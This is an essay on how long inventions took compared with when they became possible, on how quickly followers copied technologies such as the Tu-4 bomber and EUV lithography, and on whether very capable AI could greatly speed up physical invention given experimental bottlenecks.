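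Hindsight is harder to allow for, because a model asked when somebody could first have built a stethoscope has already learned that a tube carries the sound of the heart. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could ignore everything after a given date when told to. On multiple-choice questions that required working out the effects of events, the older model GPT-4o chose the answer that fitted the date limit only about half the time. When it reasoned step by step, this fell to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. Asking it to restate the date limit before answering raised its score to 65%. A newer model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 61% with or without the step-by-step instruction.

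Opus 4.7 was not among the models in that test, and recent models know the past much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Several recent reasoning models scored above 90% on its knowledge and inference questions, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. They were weaker at writing as a person of the time would have written, where the best scored 72 out of 100 on a scale where genuine passages average 90. *Chronologic* did not score any Claude models because it used them as judges. Knowing what an encyclopedia of 1897 contained is also different from knowing what a good workshop could do that year.

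If hindsight affected Opus 4.7's estimates, it probably made inventions look easier than they were, which would make the earliest possible dates too early and the gaps too long. Its training data could also have had the opposite effect. Histories of technology often explain an invention by something that had just appeared, so a model trained on them may choose an earliest possible date too close to the date of the invention itself.

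Potter's checks found that about 97% of the model's checkable claims were accurate. That is a good rate, but if an estimate rests on ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. More importantly, the checks covered only the facts, not the judgements based on them. They could confirm the date of Sprengel's pump, for example, but not whether a lamp team in 1840 would have thought of it. Potter published the prompt and the full answers, so specialists can at least dispute individual cases.

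### Wood and string

The flying shuttle is the strongest evidence that inventions do not always arrive as soon as they are possible. A weaver makes cloth by lifting every other lengthwise thread and passing a shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, through the gap. Before John Kay invented the flying shuttle, weavers passed the shuttle from hand to hand. Kay put a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and attached a string with a handle so that the weaver could jerk the shuttle across at great speed.

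In *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*, the economic historian Anton Howes notes that John Kay's flying shuttle added only wood and string to the loom. Kay needed no new science or special skill, and wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. He had no special incentive either. The shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labour, competitors pirated his patent, and angry weavers drove him to France. Howes concludes that people often fail to innovate because it doesn't occur to them, and that they pick up the habit from other innovators. He gives the example of a conference where the name tags kept flipping over, and only one person out of hundreds wrote their name on the back as well.

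Howes quotes a Victorian inventor, Bennet Woodcroft, who put the wait for the flying shuttle at more than five thousand years. That is probably too long, because the flying shuttle suits a loom with pedals that lift the threads and leave the weaver's hands free, and European weavers got such looms only in the Middle Ages. The wait was still several centuries.

A survey quoted in a comment on Howes's essay makes the wait harder to explain. About 6% of people in Britain said they had modified or invented a product in the previous three years. If weavers had done so even a hundredth as often, a million weavers would have produced 600 changes every three years. Howes could reply that modern people have picked up the habit of inventing and that weavers before 1733 had not.

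Marginal Revolution lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as the inventions furthest behind their time in Potter's results, followed by the Jacquard loom and canning. None of them needed parts accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheaf of paper. Chemists had known of ether for about three centuries before surgeons began using it widely in the 1840s. Reinforced concrete is a less clear case, because for most of history iron was probably too expensive to use inside walls. A team with period tools could have made some, but might have struggled to sell it.

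Tabarrok had been collecting "ideas behind their time" since 2010. One of his examples is the randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance. Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010) quotes his suggestion that Aristotle or one of his students could have come up with it. The principle needs no equipment. But if a treatment cuts the death rate from 30% to 20%, a trial needs about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual modern standard. Aristotle would have needed nearly 600 patients with the same illness, careful records and some theory of probability to tell a real effect from luck. Without these, he could have tested only treatments with very large effects.

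### The bearings on a wooden bicycle

The randomised trial illustrates Jason Crawford's warning in The Roots of Progress that even a minor part, material or manufacturing process can be decisive, so a historian has to examine all of them to show that somebody could have made an invention much earlier.

Crawford learned this from the bicycle. Its first ancestor was the two-wheeled running machine that Karl von Drais built in Baden in 1817, which the rider pushed along with his feet. It was made of wood with iron tyres, both of which are ancient. But a reader, Nick Szabo, told Crawford that the machine reportedly had brass bearings, which were much newer, and it may not have rolled well enough without them.

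The design was also less obvious than it looks. Inventors had been proposing human-powered vehicles since the early 1400s, but they modelled them on carriages, with four wheels and often a crew of two. Drais himself started with four wheels in 1813. These carriage-like vehicles were presumably too heavy to be practical.

By the 1860s, bicycles commonly had pedals, which were fixed directly to the front wheel. One turn of the pedals moved the bicycle one wheel circumference, or 2.2 metres for a wheel 0.7 metres across. A chain with a 3:1 gear ratio triples that distance. Matching it without a chain would require a wheel 2.1 metres across, taller than most riders. Makers enlarged the front wheel part of the way to that size in the penny-farthing, which was fast but threw its riders over the front if they stopped suddenly. The chain-driven safety bicycle succeeded in 1885, and air-filled tyres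 followed in 1888.

Crawford infers from people's willingness to ride something as dangerous as a penny-farthing that the alternatives were not yet good enough, and that they needed better tyres and light, cheap chains. In 2019 he still thought the deepest explanation for the delay was economic and cultural. In a later note on his list of late inventions, he says readers have urged him to give more weight to manufacturing.

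The cotton gin is a stronger example of an invention that came later than it could have. It was a wooden box with a wire mesh and a drum with wire teeth, simple enough that plantation owners made their own copies by hand.

It is still unclear why the hourglass seems to have appeared so late. According to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are at least 3,500 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338. People may have made hourglasses long before anyone painted one, or some detail, such as joining two bulbs with a neck of the right width, may have been harder than it seems.

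### Ten years late, eight times over

If most inventions appeared soon after they became possible, a cleverer inventor could have brought any one of them forward only a little. Someone with a perfect aeroplane design in 1870 would have had to wait for the engine, but with the same design in 1888 would have beaten the Wrights by fifteen years.

But the engine was itself an invention, and it may also have been late. Potter's estimates mostly use the actual dates of the prerequisites, so they leave out this earlier delay. Suppose that each step in a chain can start only when the one before it is finished, and that step k takes mₖ years of necessary work and gₖ years of avoidable waiting. The last invention then arrives after the sum of all the m's and g's, when it could have arrived after the sum of the m's alone.

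A hypothetical example shows how a history full of short gaps could still contain a long delay. If eight successive steps each came ten years late, none would look very late in Potter's results, but the final invention would be delayed by 80 years. If each step also needed five years of work, the time Potter gave his imaginary team, the whole chain would take 120 years. Even without the delays it would take 40, because the steps have to happen in order.

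Real chains would usually save less time. An invention often needs several things at once, and getting one of them sooner saves no time if another is still missing. Potter's rule about simple precursors also means that some gaps overlap. If the lamp's gap already includes time when a lamp team could have invented Sprengel's pump, adding the pump's own gap counts those years twice.

Some inventions influenced later ones without being necessary for them. Asterisk describes a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections between them. One chain runs from Samuel Colt's revolver to the astronomer Pierre Janssen's "photographic revolver" of 1874, then to a camera shaped like a gun, and probably on to Edison's film camera of 1891. The revolver gave Janssen an idea for a mechanism, but somebody could have made a film camera without it, so a revolver invented ten years earlier might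 not have led to films any sooner.

Citations give a rough idea of how quickly one step follows another. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes how Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly 5 million American patents to 32 million scientific papers. The average lag was about six years when a patent cited a paper directly, and typically up to twenty when the connection ran through other papers or patents. This fits the idea that inventions build up through short steps, though inventors sometimes cite papers they didn't need, and a patent is far from a finished product.

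The wait for a finished product can be much longer. *Timelines of translational science* examined 138 drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2014. For the 102 whose research followed a clear growth curve, the median time from the start of research on the drug's target was 28 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to approval. Research on the target took a median of 25 years to mature, and no drug won approval before its target research had matured. It is hard to say how much of those 25 years a better researcher could have avoided.

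## How fast followers catch up when they know the answer

A country that copies a rival's machine already knows that the idea works, which inventors usually don't, and it often has a sample to take apart. Most of the remaining work is manufacturing, so followers are a reasonable stand-in for an inventor who has already solved the design problem. In the 1940s the Soviet Union copied an American bomber and a British jet engine within a few years. China has needed decades to make modern jet engines, and it still can't make the machines that print the most advanced computer chips.

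### A bomber in two years

American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union in 1944, and the Soviets kept three of them. According to CBS News, engineers took one apart, used another for test flights and left the third untouched as a model. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft as fast as possible instead of finishing a similar bomber of his own. About 900 factories and institutes took part, and they finished the design work within a year. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after the order. According to MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4*, it entered large-scale service in 1949 and weighed only about 1% more than the original.

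Even the aluminium skin caused trouble, because Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric thicknesses. A sheet a sixteenth of an inch thick measures 1.59 mm. Replacing it with 1.5 mm sheet makes a part about 6% thinner, while 1.8 mm sheet makes it 13% heavier. The engineers therefore had to reconsider the strength of parts they were supposed to copy exactly.

Tupolev's team copied the American B-29 bomber to make the Tu-4, but did not try to copy its engine. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Tu-4 used a Soviet engine by Arkady Shvetsov but kept the B-29's turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings. Soviet industry could already build a large piston engine, so the team could concentrate on what that industry lacked.

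### A jet engine from Rolls-Royce

In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered Nene and Derwent jet engines from Rolls-Royce, and the British government agreed to the sale. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair* quotes the Air Ministry's assurance that the firm was confident of keeping "several steps ahead" of any customer. The buyers also received technical documents, according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500*, so they had to guess less than Tupolev did.

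A junior minister later gave Parliament the dates, which FlightGlobal reported. Britain had supplied the Soviets with 35 Nene and 30 Derwent engines by 1948. That July the Soviets had a Nene-powered prototype of the MiG-15 fighter. By October 1949, about three and a half years after the first order, the fighter was in squadron service and a Soviet factory was making an almost exact copy of the engine.

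Daily Kos' *Icons of Aviation History* repeats a popular story that Soviet visitors walked round the Rolls-Royce factory in soft-soled shoes to pick up metal shavings, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. The shavings would have mattered little once the engines arrived, since chemists could then analyse the actual parts. But engineers can know what is in an alloy without knowing how to make it. The first Soviet copy had problems with its metals, and engineers had to develop a slightly redesigned version whose metallurgy was closer to the original.

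The minister estimated that Britain had led the Soviets by five years in 1946, and a colleague had put the effect of the sale at about two years. By those estimates, getting a finished design with samples and drawings saved the Soviets about two of the five years. Both figures come from a political argument about the sale, so they are only rough.

### China's jet engines

China tried the same route. In the 1970s it acquired the Spey, another Rolls-Royce engine, but struggled to absorb the technology. Decades later its defence ministry still admitted a "definite gap" between Chinese military technology and that of some developed countries, according to *Not Top Gun Yet*, a Reuters report on fighter engines reprinted by 50skyshades. China has since fitted its own engines to its best fighters, decades after it acquired the Spey.

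The political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was before the First World War, when Germany could build a battleship to rival Britain's Dreadnought. They say imitation no longer saves time or money.

The Nene jet engine had solid turbine blades, while modern fighter engines have hollow single-crystal ones. Someone who cuts up a modern blade can measure its passages and analyse the alloy, but can't tell how fast the foundry lowered the mould, how it treated the ceramic core or how many castings it threw away. According to CSIS's *Powering Proliferation*, engine-making countries have built up this kind of expertise over decades.

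Testing adds more time. A fault that appears only after 5,000 hours takes seven months of continuous running to find, and confirming the fix takes another seven. Testing at higher temperatures is quicker but misses some faults.

### Light that glass absorbs

Chip-making is a harder case. A lithography machine projects part of a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive layer. Abbe's formula gives the finest spacing the pattern can have. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which gives a numerical aperture of 1.35. Their finest spacing is 193 / 2.7, or 71 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33, their finest spacing is 13.5 / 0.66, or about 20 nanometres.

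EUV light is difficult to make. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to keep the light's whole path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, according to the German optics firm ZEISS, so after ten reflections at most about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) is left. With mirrors that reflect 65%, only 1.3% would be left, so a small shortfall in each mirror roughly halves the machine's output.

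To reflect this well, a mirror needs a stack of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about half a wavelength thick, or 6.75 nanometres, so that the reflections from successive pairs reinforce one another. Fraunhofer IOF, a German research institute, had to keep the layer thickness accurate to within 0.015 nanometres, or 0.2% of a pair, for the mirror that collected the light in an early machine.

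The surface underneath has to be just as good. ZEISS says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the largest bump would be 0.1 mm high. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines, gives 1 mm for the same comparison in *Lenses and mirrors*, but also says the surface is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. On a mirror half a metre across, the ZEISS figure works out at 0.06 nanometres and the ASML figure at 0.6 nanometres, which is more than two atoms. Only the ZEISS figure fits ASML's description of the surface. James Short's best telescope mirror was out by over 500 times as much as the ZEISS figure.

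The stage, which carries the wafer under the light, has to line up each new pattern with those already on the wafer. ASML's best DUV machines do this to within 2.5 nanometres while handling 330 wafers an hour. EUV machines make finer patterns, so they should need at least the same accuracy. A silicon wafer 300 mm across expands by about 780 nanometres when it warms by one degree Celsius, so an uncorrected change of about three thousandths of a degree would use up the whole 2.5 nanometres.

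### Thirty-three years

In Japan, Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, using the new layered mirrors. The audience for his 1986 talk was highly sceptical, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. They had some reason to be, because making and testing such precisely curved mirrors was then "an art not a science", according to a talk at the EUV Lithography Symposium (2016). Kinoshita (2005) says in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* that every component needed sub-nanometre accuracy.

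An American consortium began commercial development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1997. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and shipped demonstration machines from 2006, but the first commercial electronics made with EUV did not appear until 2019. The machines needed years of improvement after they could print a pattern. According to World of Photonics' interview with the ZEISS manager Peter Kürz, *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, EUV pays for itself only above about 125 wafers an hour, and in 2014 the machines processed ten. Later machines exceeded 170.

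Some of the delay came from missing instruments. For ASML's newest EUV machines, nobody had equipment that could measure the mirrors accurately enough, so ZEISS and ASML developed it alongside the optics. The measuring machine weighs 150 tonnes, according to Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*. It measures mirrors, as John Hadley's candle and pinhole did, but a theorist could not have built it from shop-bought parts.

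### China's prototype

The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell China an EUV machine, so China has been building its own. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed a prototype in Shenzhen, finished in early 2025, that fills nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers built it using parts salvaged from older ASML machines. It makes EUV light, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), the machine had still not exposed a wafer by August 2026. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

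China's EUV light sources are still far too weak for commercial chip production. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts, and a prototype that the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled in October 2026 produces 15, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. If the figures are comparable, an exposure that takes one second with ASML's source would take 40 seconds with the start-up's. Another team converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial machine needs about 5.5%, so the team would need about 1.6 times the laser power to produce the same output.

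Optics are probably the bigger problem. Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's shortcomings mainly on the lack of mirrors like those from ZEISS, each of which takes months to make. China has trouble even with the older DUV machines, which use lenses. It planned to build about five of its most advanced type in 2026, compared with ASML's roughly 130 a year. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese model contains ZEISS lenses.

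In November 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind in EUV lithography, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the export rules, but independent estimates are similar. Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

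Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history to estimate when China might start large-scale chip production with EUV. ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 came 12 to 14 years before a chipmaker used EUV to mass-produce its "5 nm" chips (a name for a generation, not a measurement). If China's 2025 prototype is at the same stage as those machines, large-scale production would start between 2037 and 2039. Counting instead from the start of each side's commercial effort gives 2038 to 2044.

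These calculations are based on one company and assume a follower saves no time. Low and colleagues treat them as a starting point and list reasons to adjust them in both directions. China can skip some dead ends, such as ASML's attempt to use xenon instead of tin, but its suppliers are much less experienced.

Knowing the answer may already have saved China some time. ASML shipped its demonstration machines nine years after the American consortium started. China's prototype came ten years after EUV became an official goal in 2015, but only four years after serious work began in about 2021. The saving so far is therefore between zero and five years, depending on which start date is used. China also had ASML's own parts and people to help.

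### Skill that nobody wrote down

The ASML veterans may have mattered more than the parts. Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them, even though engineers had old machines to take apart and decades of published research. China offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. In a 2021 survey that Low and colleagues cite, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chip-making equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

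A lot of engineering knowledge is unwritten. A technician may recognise from a slight change in a reading that a mirror needs realigning, without ever having put the rule into words. Written instructions leave out what everybody in the original factory takes for granted. People take this knowledge with them when they change employers. The chip executive Liang Mong Song brought engineers with him to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and reportedly raised the share of good chips in one process from 3% to 95% in under a year.

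The EUV project is trying to recover this kind of knowledge by having about a hundred recent graduates take apart lithography components and reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and graduates who succeed get a bonus. They should learn how the parts fit together, but they are less likely to learn how ZEISS polished a mirror.

### Why some copies were quick

The table sets the cases side by side. The last two columns are rough judgements.

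| Copy | Time taken | What the follower could already make | Main difficulty | One round of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 bomber | 2 years to first flight, 4 to large-scale service | most parts, including an engine | American alloys and sheet sizes | a flight |
| Nene engine | about 3.5 years to production | most parts | metals for the hot section | days on a test stand |
| Chinese fighter engines | decades | simpler engines | casting blades, long life | months of running |
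| Chinese EUV machine | 4–10 years to a prototype, no chips yet | few of the critical parts | mirrors, light source, reliability | months for a new mirror, then trial production |

The supply chain seems to explain the most about how fast followers catch up. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and some, like ZEISS, were already the best in the world at their work before EUV. Stalin could set 900 factories to work on a bomber because those factories existed and mostly knew their trades. A follower with money can hire more polishers, but if each new mirror takes six months to make and measure, and each depends on the results from the last one, ten attempts take five years.

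Chipmakers also have to help test the machines, because some faults show up only when a machine processes real wafers day after day. Chinese chipmakers long avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's wasted fewer wafers, so the domestic machines didn't get the use that would have improved them. Export controls may have helped China here by leaving its chipmakers with less choice.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the two quick cases are Soviet and from the 1940s, while the slow ones are Chinese and recent. Comparing industries within China partly avoids this problem. In 2025 Chinese chip factories bought over 40% of their etching and film-coating equipment from domestic suppliers, but only 18% of their lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. The country, the period and the government's determination were the same, so the technology must account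 for much of the difference.

Export controls make China's progress slower than a well-supplied follower's would be. But Canon and Nikon, Japanese firms with long experience of making lithography machines, faced no such controls and still failed to turn EUV into a product.

Followers were also no cleverer than the people they followed, and they knew less about the design. A copyist doesn't know which dimensions matter, as the original engineer does, and so has to reproduce everything to be safe, as Tupolev's team did. A much better designer might find a way to do without the hardest parts, and China has tried to do this. Its chipmakers already use DUV machines to print a fine pattern in several overlapping exposures, which takes more steps and spoils more chips. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to replace the tin plasma with a particle accelerator, which would need a ring 100 to 150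 metres in circumference. That might solve the problem of weak light, but the machine would still need the mirrors.

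## Whether very capable AI could skip the steps

China's engineers know which EUV design works but are still years from matching it. Very capable AI could apply far more thinking to such a problem than any country has. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, expects this to change physical technology very quickly. In Cotra's scenario, a huge population of superhuman AIs takes over invention, and within a year or two they "will likely develop truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things on the scale of molecules) and spacecraft that travel at nearly light speed.

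Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this prediction and splits it into two claims. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds it quite plausible that AIs will improve very fast once they do all AI research. It is much less sure that enough expert AIs could then build almost anything in a couple of years, because hardly anyone has estimated how hard particular technologies would be to build. It wants researchers to pick one technology, state their assumptions about the AIs and their robots, and work out how long building it would take. It knows of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a very simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

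Calculations of this kind can be right long before anyone can act on them. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. A useful estimate for nanotechnology would have to include the work between showing that something is possible and building it.

In a more detailed and more cautious forecast, Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AIs that beat the best human experts at any work done on a computer will probably arrive in the early 2030s. Human workers could then build robots for them, and "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years" the AIs could be running the factories that make their own chips, including the repairs and the raw materials. Cotra is very uncertain how hard this would be.

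### Twenty years with the thinking removed

A simple argument for very fast invention is to divide the time humans would need by the AI's speed-up. *The future will be weirder than that* suggests that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could do 500 years of invention in about five. That holds only if every step, including the experiments, speeds up a hundredfold.

Suppose an invention takes 20 years, of which 12 go on thinking and 8 on making and testing things. If the thinking takes no time at all, the invention still takes 8 years, a 2.5-fold gain. Halving the physical trials as well brings it down to 4 years, a fivefold gain. In general, if a fraction f of the work goes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

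1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, and *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science. With f = 0.6, thinking a hundred times faster cuts the 20 years to 8.12, and infinitely fast thinking saves only another six weeks. With the same f, the hundredfold speedup would cut the 500 years to 203.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous, accept this logic. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

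Once thinking is quick, any further gain has to come from the physical work. The eight years of trials might consist of sixteen six-month rounds of building something, running it and taking it apart. If better designs cut the number of rounds to four, the trials take two years and the total gain is tenfold.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also expects a roughly tenfold speedup in biology, where he thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He imagines millions of AI geniuses thinking 10 to 100 times faster than people, so he already allows for a lot of waiting. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his list of the main obstacles: "data, the speed of the physical world, and intrinsic complexity".

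The 12 and the 8 are only an illustration, and real inventions vary widely. John Hadley's mirror test and William Pfann's zone refining mostly needed someone to think of them, but General Electric's titanium aluminide blades needed years of casting and testing.

### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists have a more flexible way to describe how far one input can replace another. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the amount of equipment and experiments, both set to 1 today. With equal weights, the rate of progress is

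Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily thinking can substitute for equipment. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) while K stays at 1. A 2014 estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. On that estimate, unlimited thinking would speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

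| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |

The choice of ρ matters little if the amount of thinking increases tenfold, but a great deal if it is unlimited. The unlimited case is the most relevant here, and there is no data on it.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects to using such estimates to predict how fast AI can improve its own software, where K is computing power (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). It points out that economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold, so applying the result to a millionfold increase is a huge extrapolation. The estimates also describe the effect of more workers,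 not of cleverer or faster ones. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one, their median guess was about six times.

Forethought also notes that estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, possibly because people reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. AIs might reorganise in days or weeks. They might also have several routes to better software and need only one that avoids the bottleneck. As algorithms become more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments. Forethought concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

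Only some of this applies to physical invention. The problems of extrapolating so far and of ignoring cleverer workers apply to turbines as much as to software. But reorganising production around abundant AI thinking takes longer when it means building new factories, and a better algorithm doesn't let a furnace produce more castings. Forethought itself says that a washing machine factory has much less to gain than an AI laboratory from optimising every part of its work. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for inventing jet engines, so −0.4 is at best a starting point.

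The economist Benjamin Jones gives a gloomier estimate in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks that hold one another back, and cites earlier work in which the typical scientific or technical field had a value equivalent to a ρ of about −1. He gives the example of economics, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding has not advanced at anything like that rate.

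In Jones's model, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and materials. If these became infinitely productive, research would be 1.5 times as fast. Moving the freed money to the remaining tasks would speed it up by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast overall. If infinitely good AI also did a quarter of the researchers' own tasks, research would be 4 times as fast, and if it did 90% of them, 225 times as fast.

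The figure of 225 depends on more money speeding up the remaining work. A laboratory can prepare samples faster by hiring more technicians, but spending more won't make a 5,000-hour engine test finish sooner. If money doesn't help at all, the figure falls to 15.

### Learning more from fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better thinking could shorten the time spent in the workshop, because existing observations are sometimes enough to work out the answer. Their main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested it against new data in 1919, but careful physicists already had good reason to believe it because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the stronger claim that a large enough team of experts could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or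 two frames of a picture.

The argument works best for simple laws that apply everywhere, because they leave traces in many kinds of old data. Whether a new alloy will form brittle plates after 10,000 hours in a turbine depends on its exact composition and on how the foundry treated it. If nobody has made the alloy, the old data may narrow the possibilities but not be enough to predict the result.

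Simulation could fill part of that gap. Engineers already use it widely, and AI is making it easier. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that runs complex materials simulations from start to finish. But simulating a turbine blade atom by atom for its whole working life would take far too long. Such simulations move forward in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so 25,000 hours of operation would take about 9 × 10²² steps. At a million steps a second, the computer would need almost three billion years. Engineers therefore use coarser models, which depend on measurements of real metal. Very capable AI might find much better approximations through reasoning alone, but somebody would still have to check them against experiments.

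Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* mocks the extreme version of this hope, in which superintelligence will "simulate the human condition from first principles". That version is a bit easy to attack. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results, and most of their suggestions are ways to use fewer or quicker tests.

Finding a quicker test is perhaps the most promising of these for engineering. Metallurgists already speed up creep tests on alloys by raising the temperature, though this can miss some faults.

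Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building a device that works whichever theory is right. They say the makers of GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Covering both possibilities is easy when the only difference is a clock setting, but an engine-maker unsure which of two alloys will last has to cast blades from both and test them.

The AI could also choose a different invention. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an answer on a website of common questions about AI, suggests that a superintelligence could search all possible routes to a technology and take the one that needs the fewest experiments, even if people would never have chosen it. Isaac Newton's flat mirror, James Watt's linkage and the Sten gun were successes of this kind. But it is hard to know beforehand which route will need few experiments, since problems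 can be unexpected, as when bits of furnace lining ruined jet-engine bearings, which nobody had predicted.

### Many experiments at once

If each attempt has a one in ten chance of working, a laboratory that makes them one after another will need ten on average. A laboratory that makes 22 at the same time has a 90% chance of at least one success in a single round. With enough robots and money, a laboratory can speed up in this way without being any cleverer.

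Running trials in parallel becomes much harder when each choice depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a process has six stages with ten options at each. Testing the stages in order takes 60 trials over six rounds. Testing them in a single round means trying all one million combinations. If better theory rules out seven of the ten options at each stage, only 729 combinations are left, and a large automated laboratory could try them all at once.

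Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that most models of AI progress ignore the limits on how much R&D can be done in parallel. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

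A large number of AIs may also duplicate one another's work. Trammell points out that copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI teams to become more varied, and they can already share notes far more easily than people can. He still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly in many fields, but says nobody has measured how many researchers a project can use at once or how quickly that number can grow.

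Life tests are the clearest case of work that can't be done in parallel. An engine-maker that needs to know whether a blade will last 25,000 hours can't find out by running 25,000 blades for an hour each. It could decide not to wait and accept that some engines will fail, as Germany did with the Jumo 004. An AI that needed engines quickly might make the same choice, particularly for machines that carry no people.

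### Factories that build factories

Ten times as much equipment raises the ceiling in the economists' formula from 5.7 to 57 when ρ is −0.4. If robots could build more robots and double the world's equipment every year, there would be 128 times as much after seven years. The strongest forecasts of fast invention rely on this kind of growth as well as on intelligence.

This growth would start slowly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new AI takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Robots might shorten all these times as they improve. Forethought gives roughly a 90% chance that progress would eventually accelerate once AIs and robots did all the work of improving software, designing chips and making them. This estimate leaves aside obstacles such as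 regulation and war.

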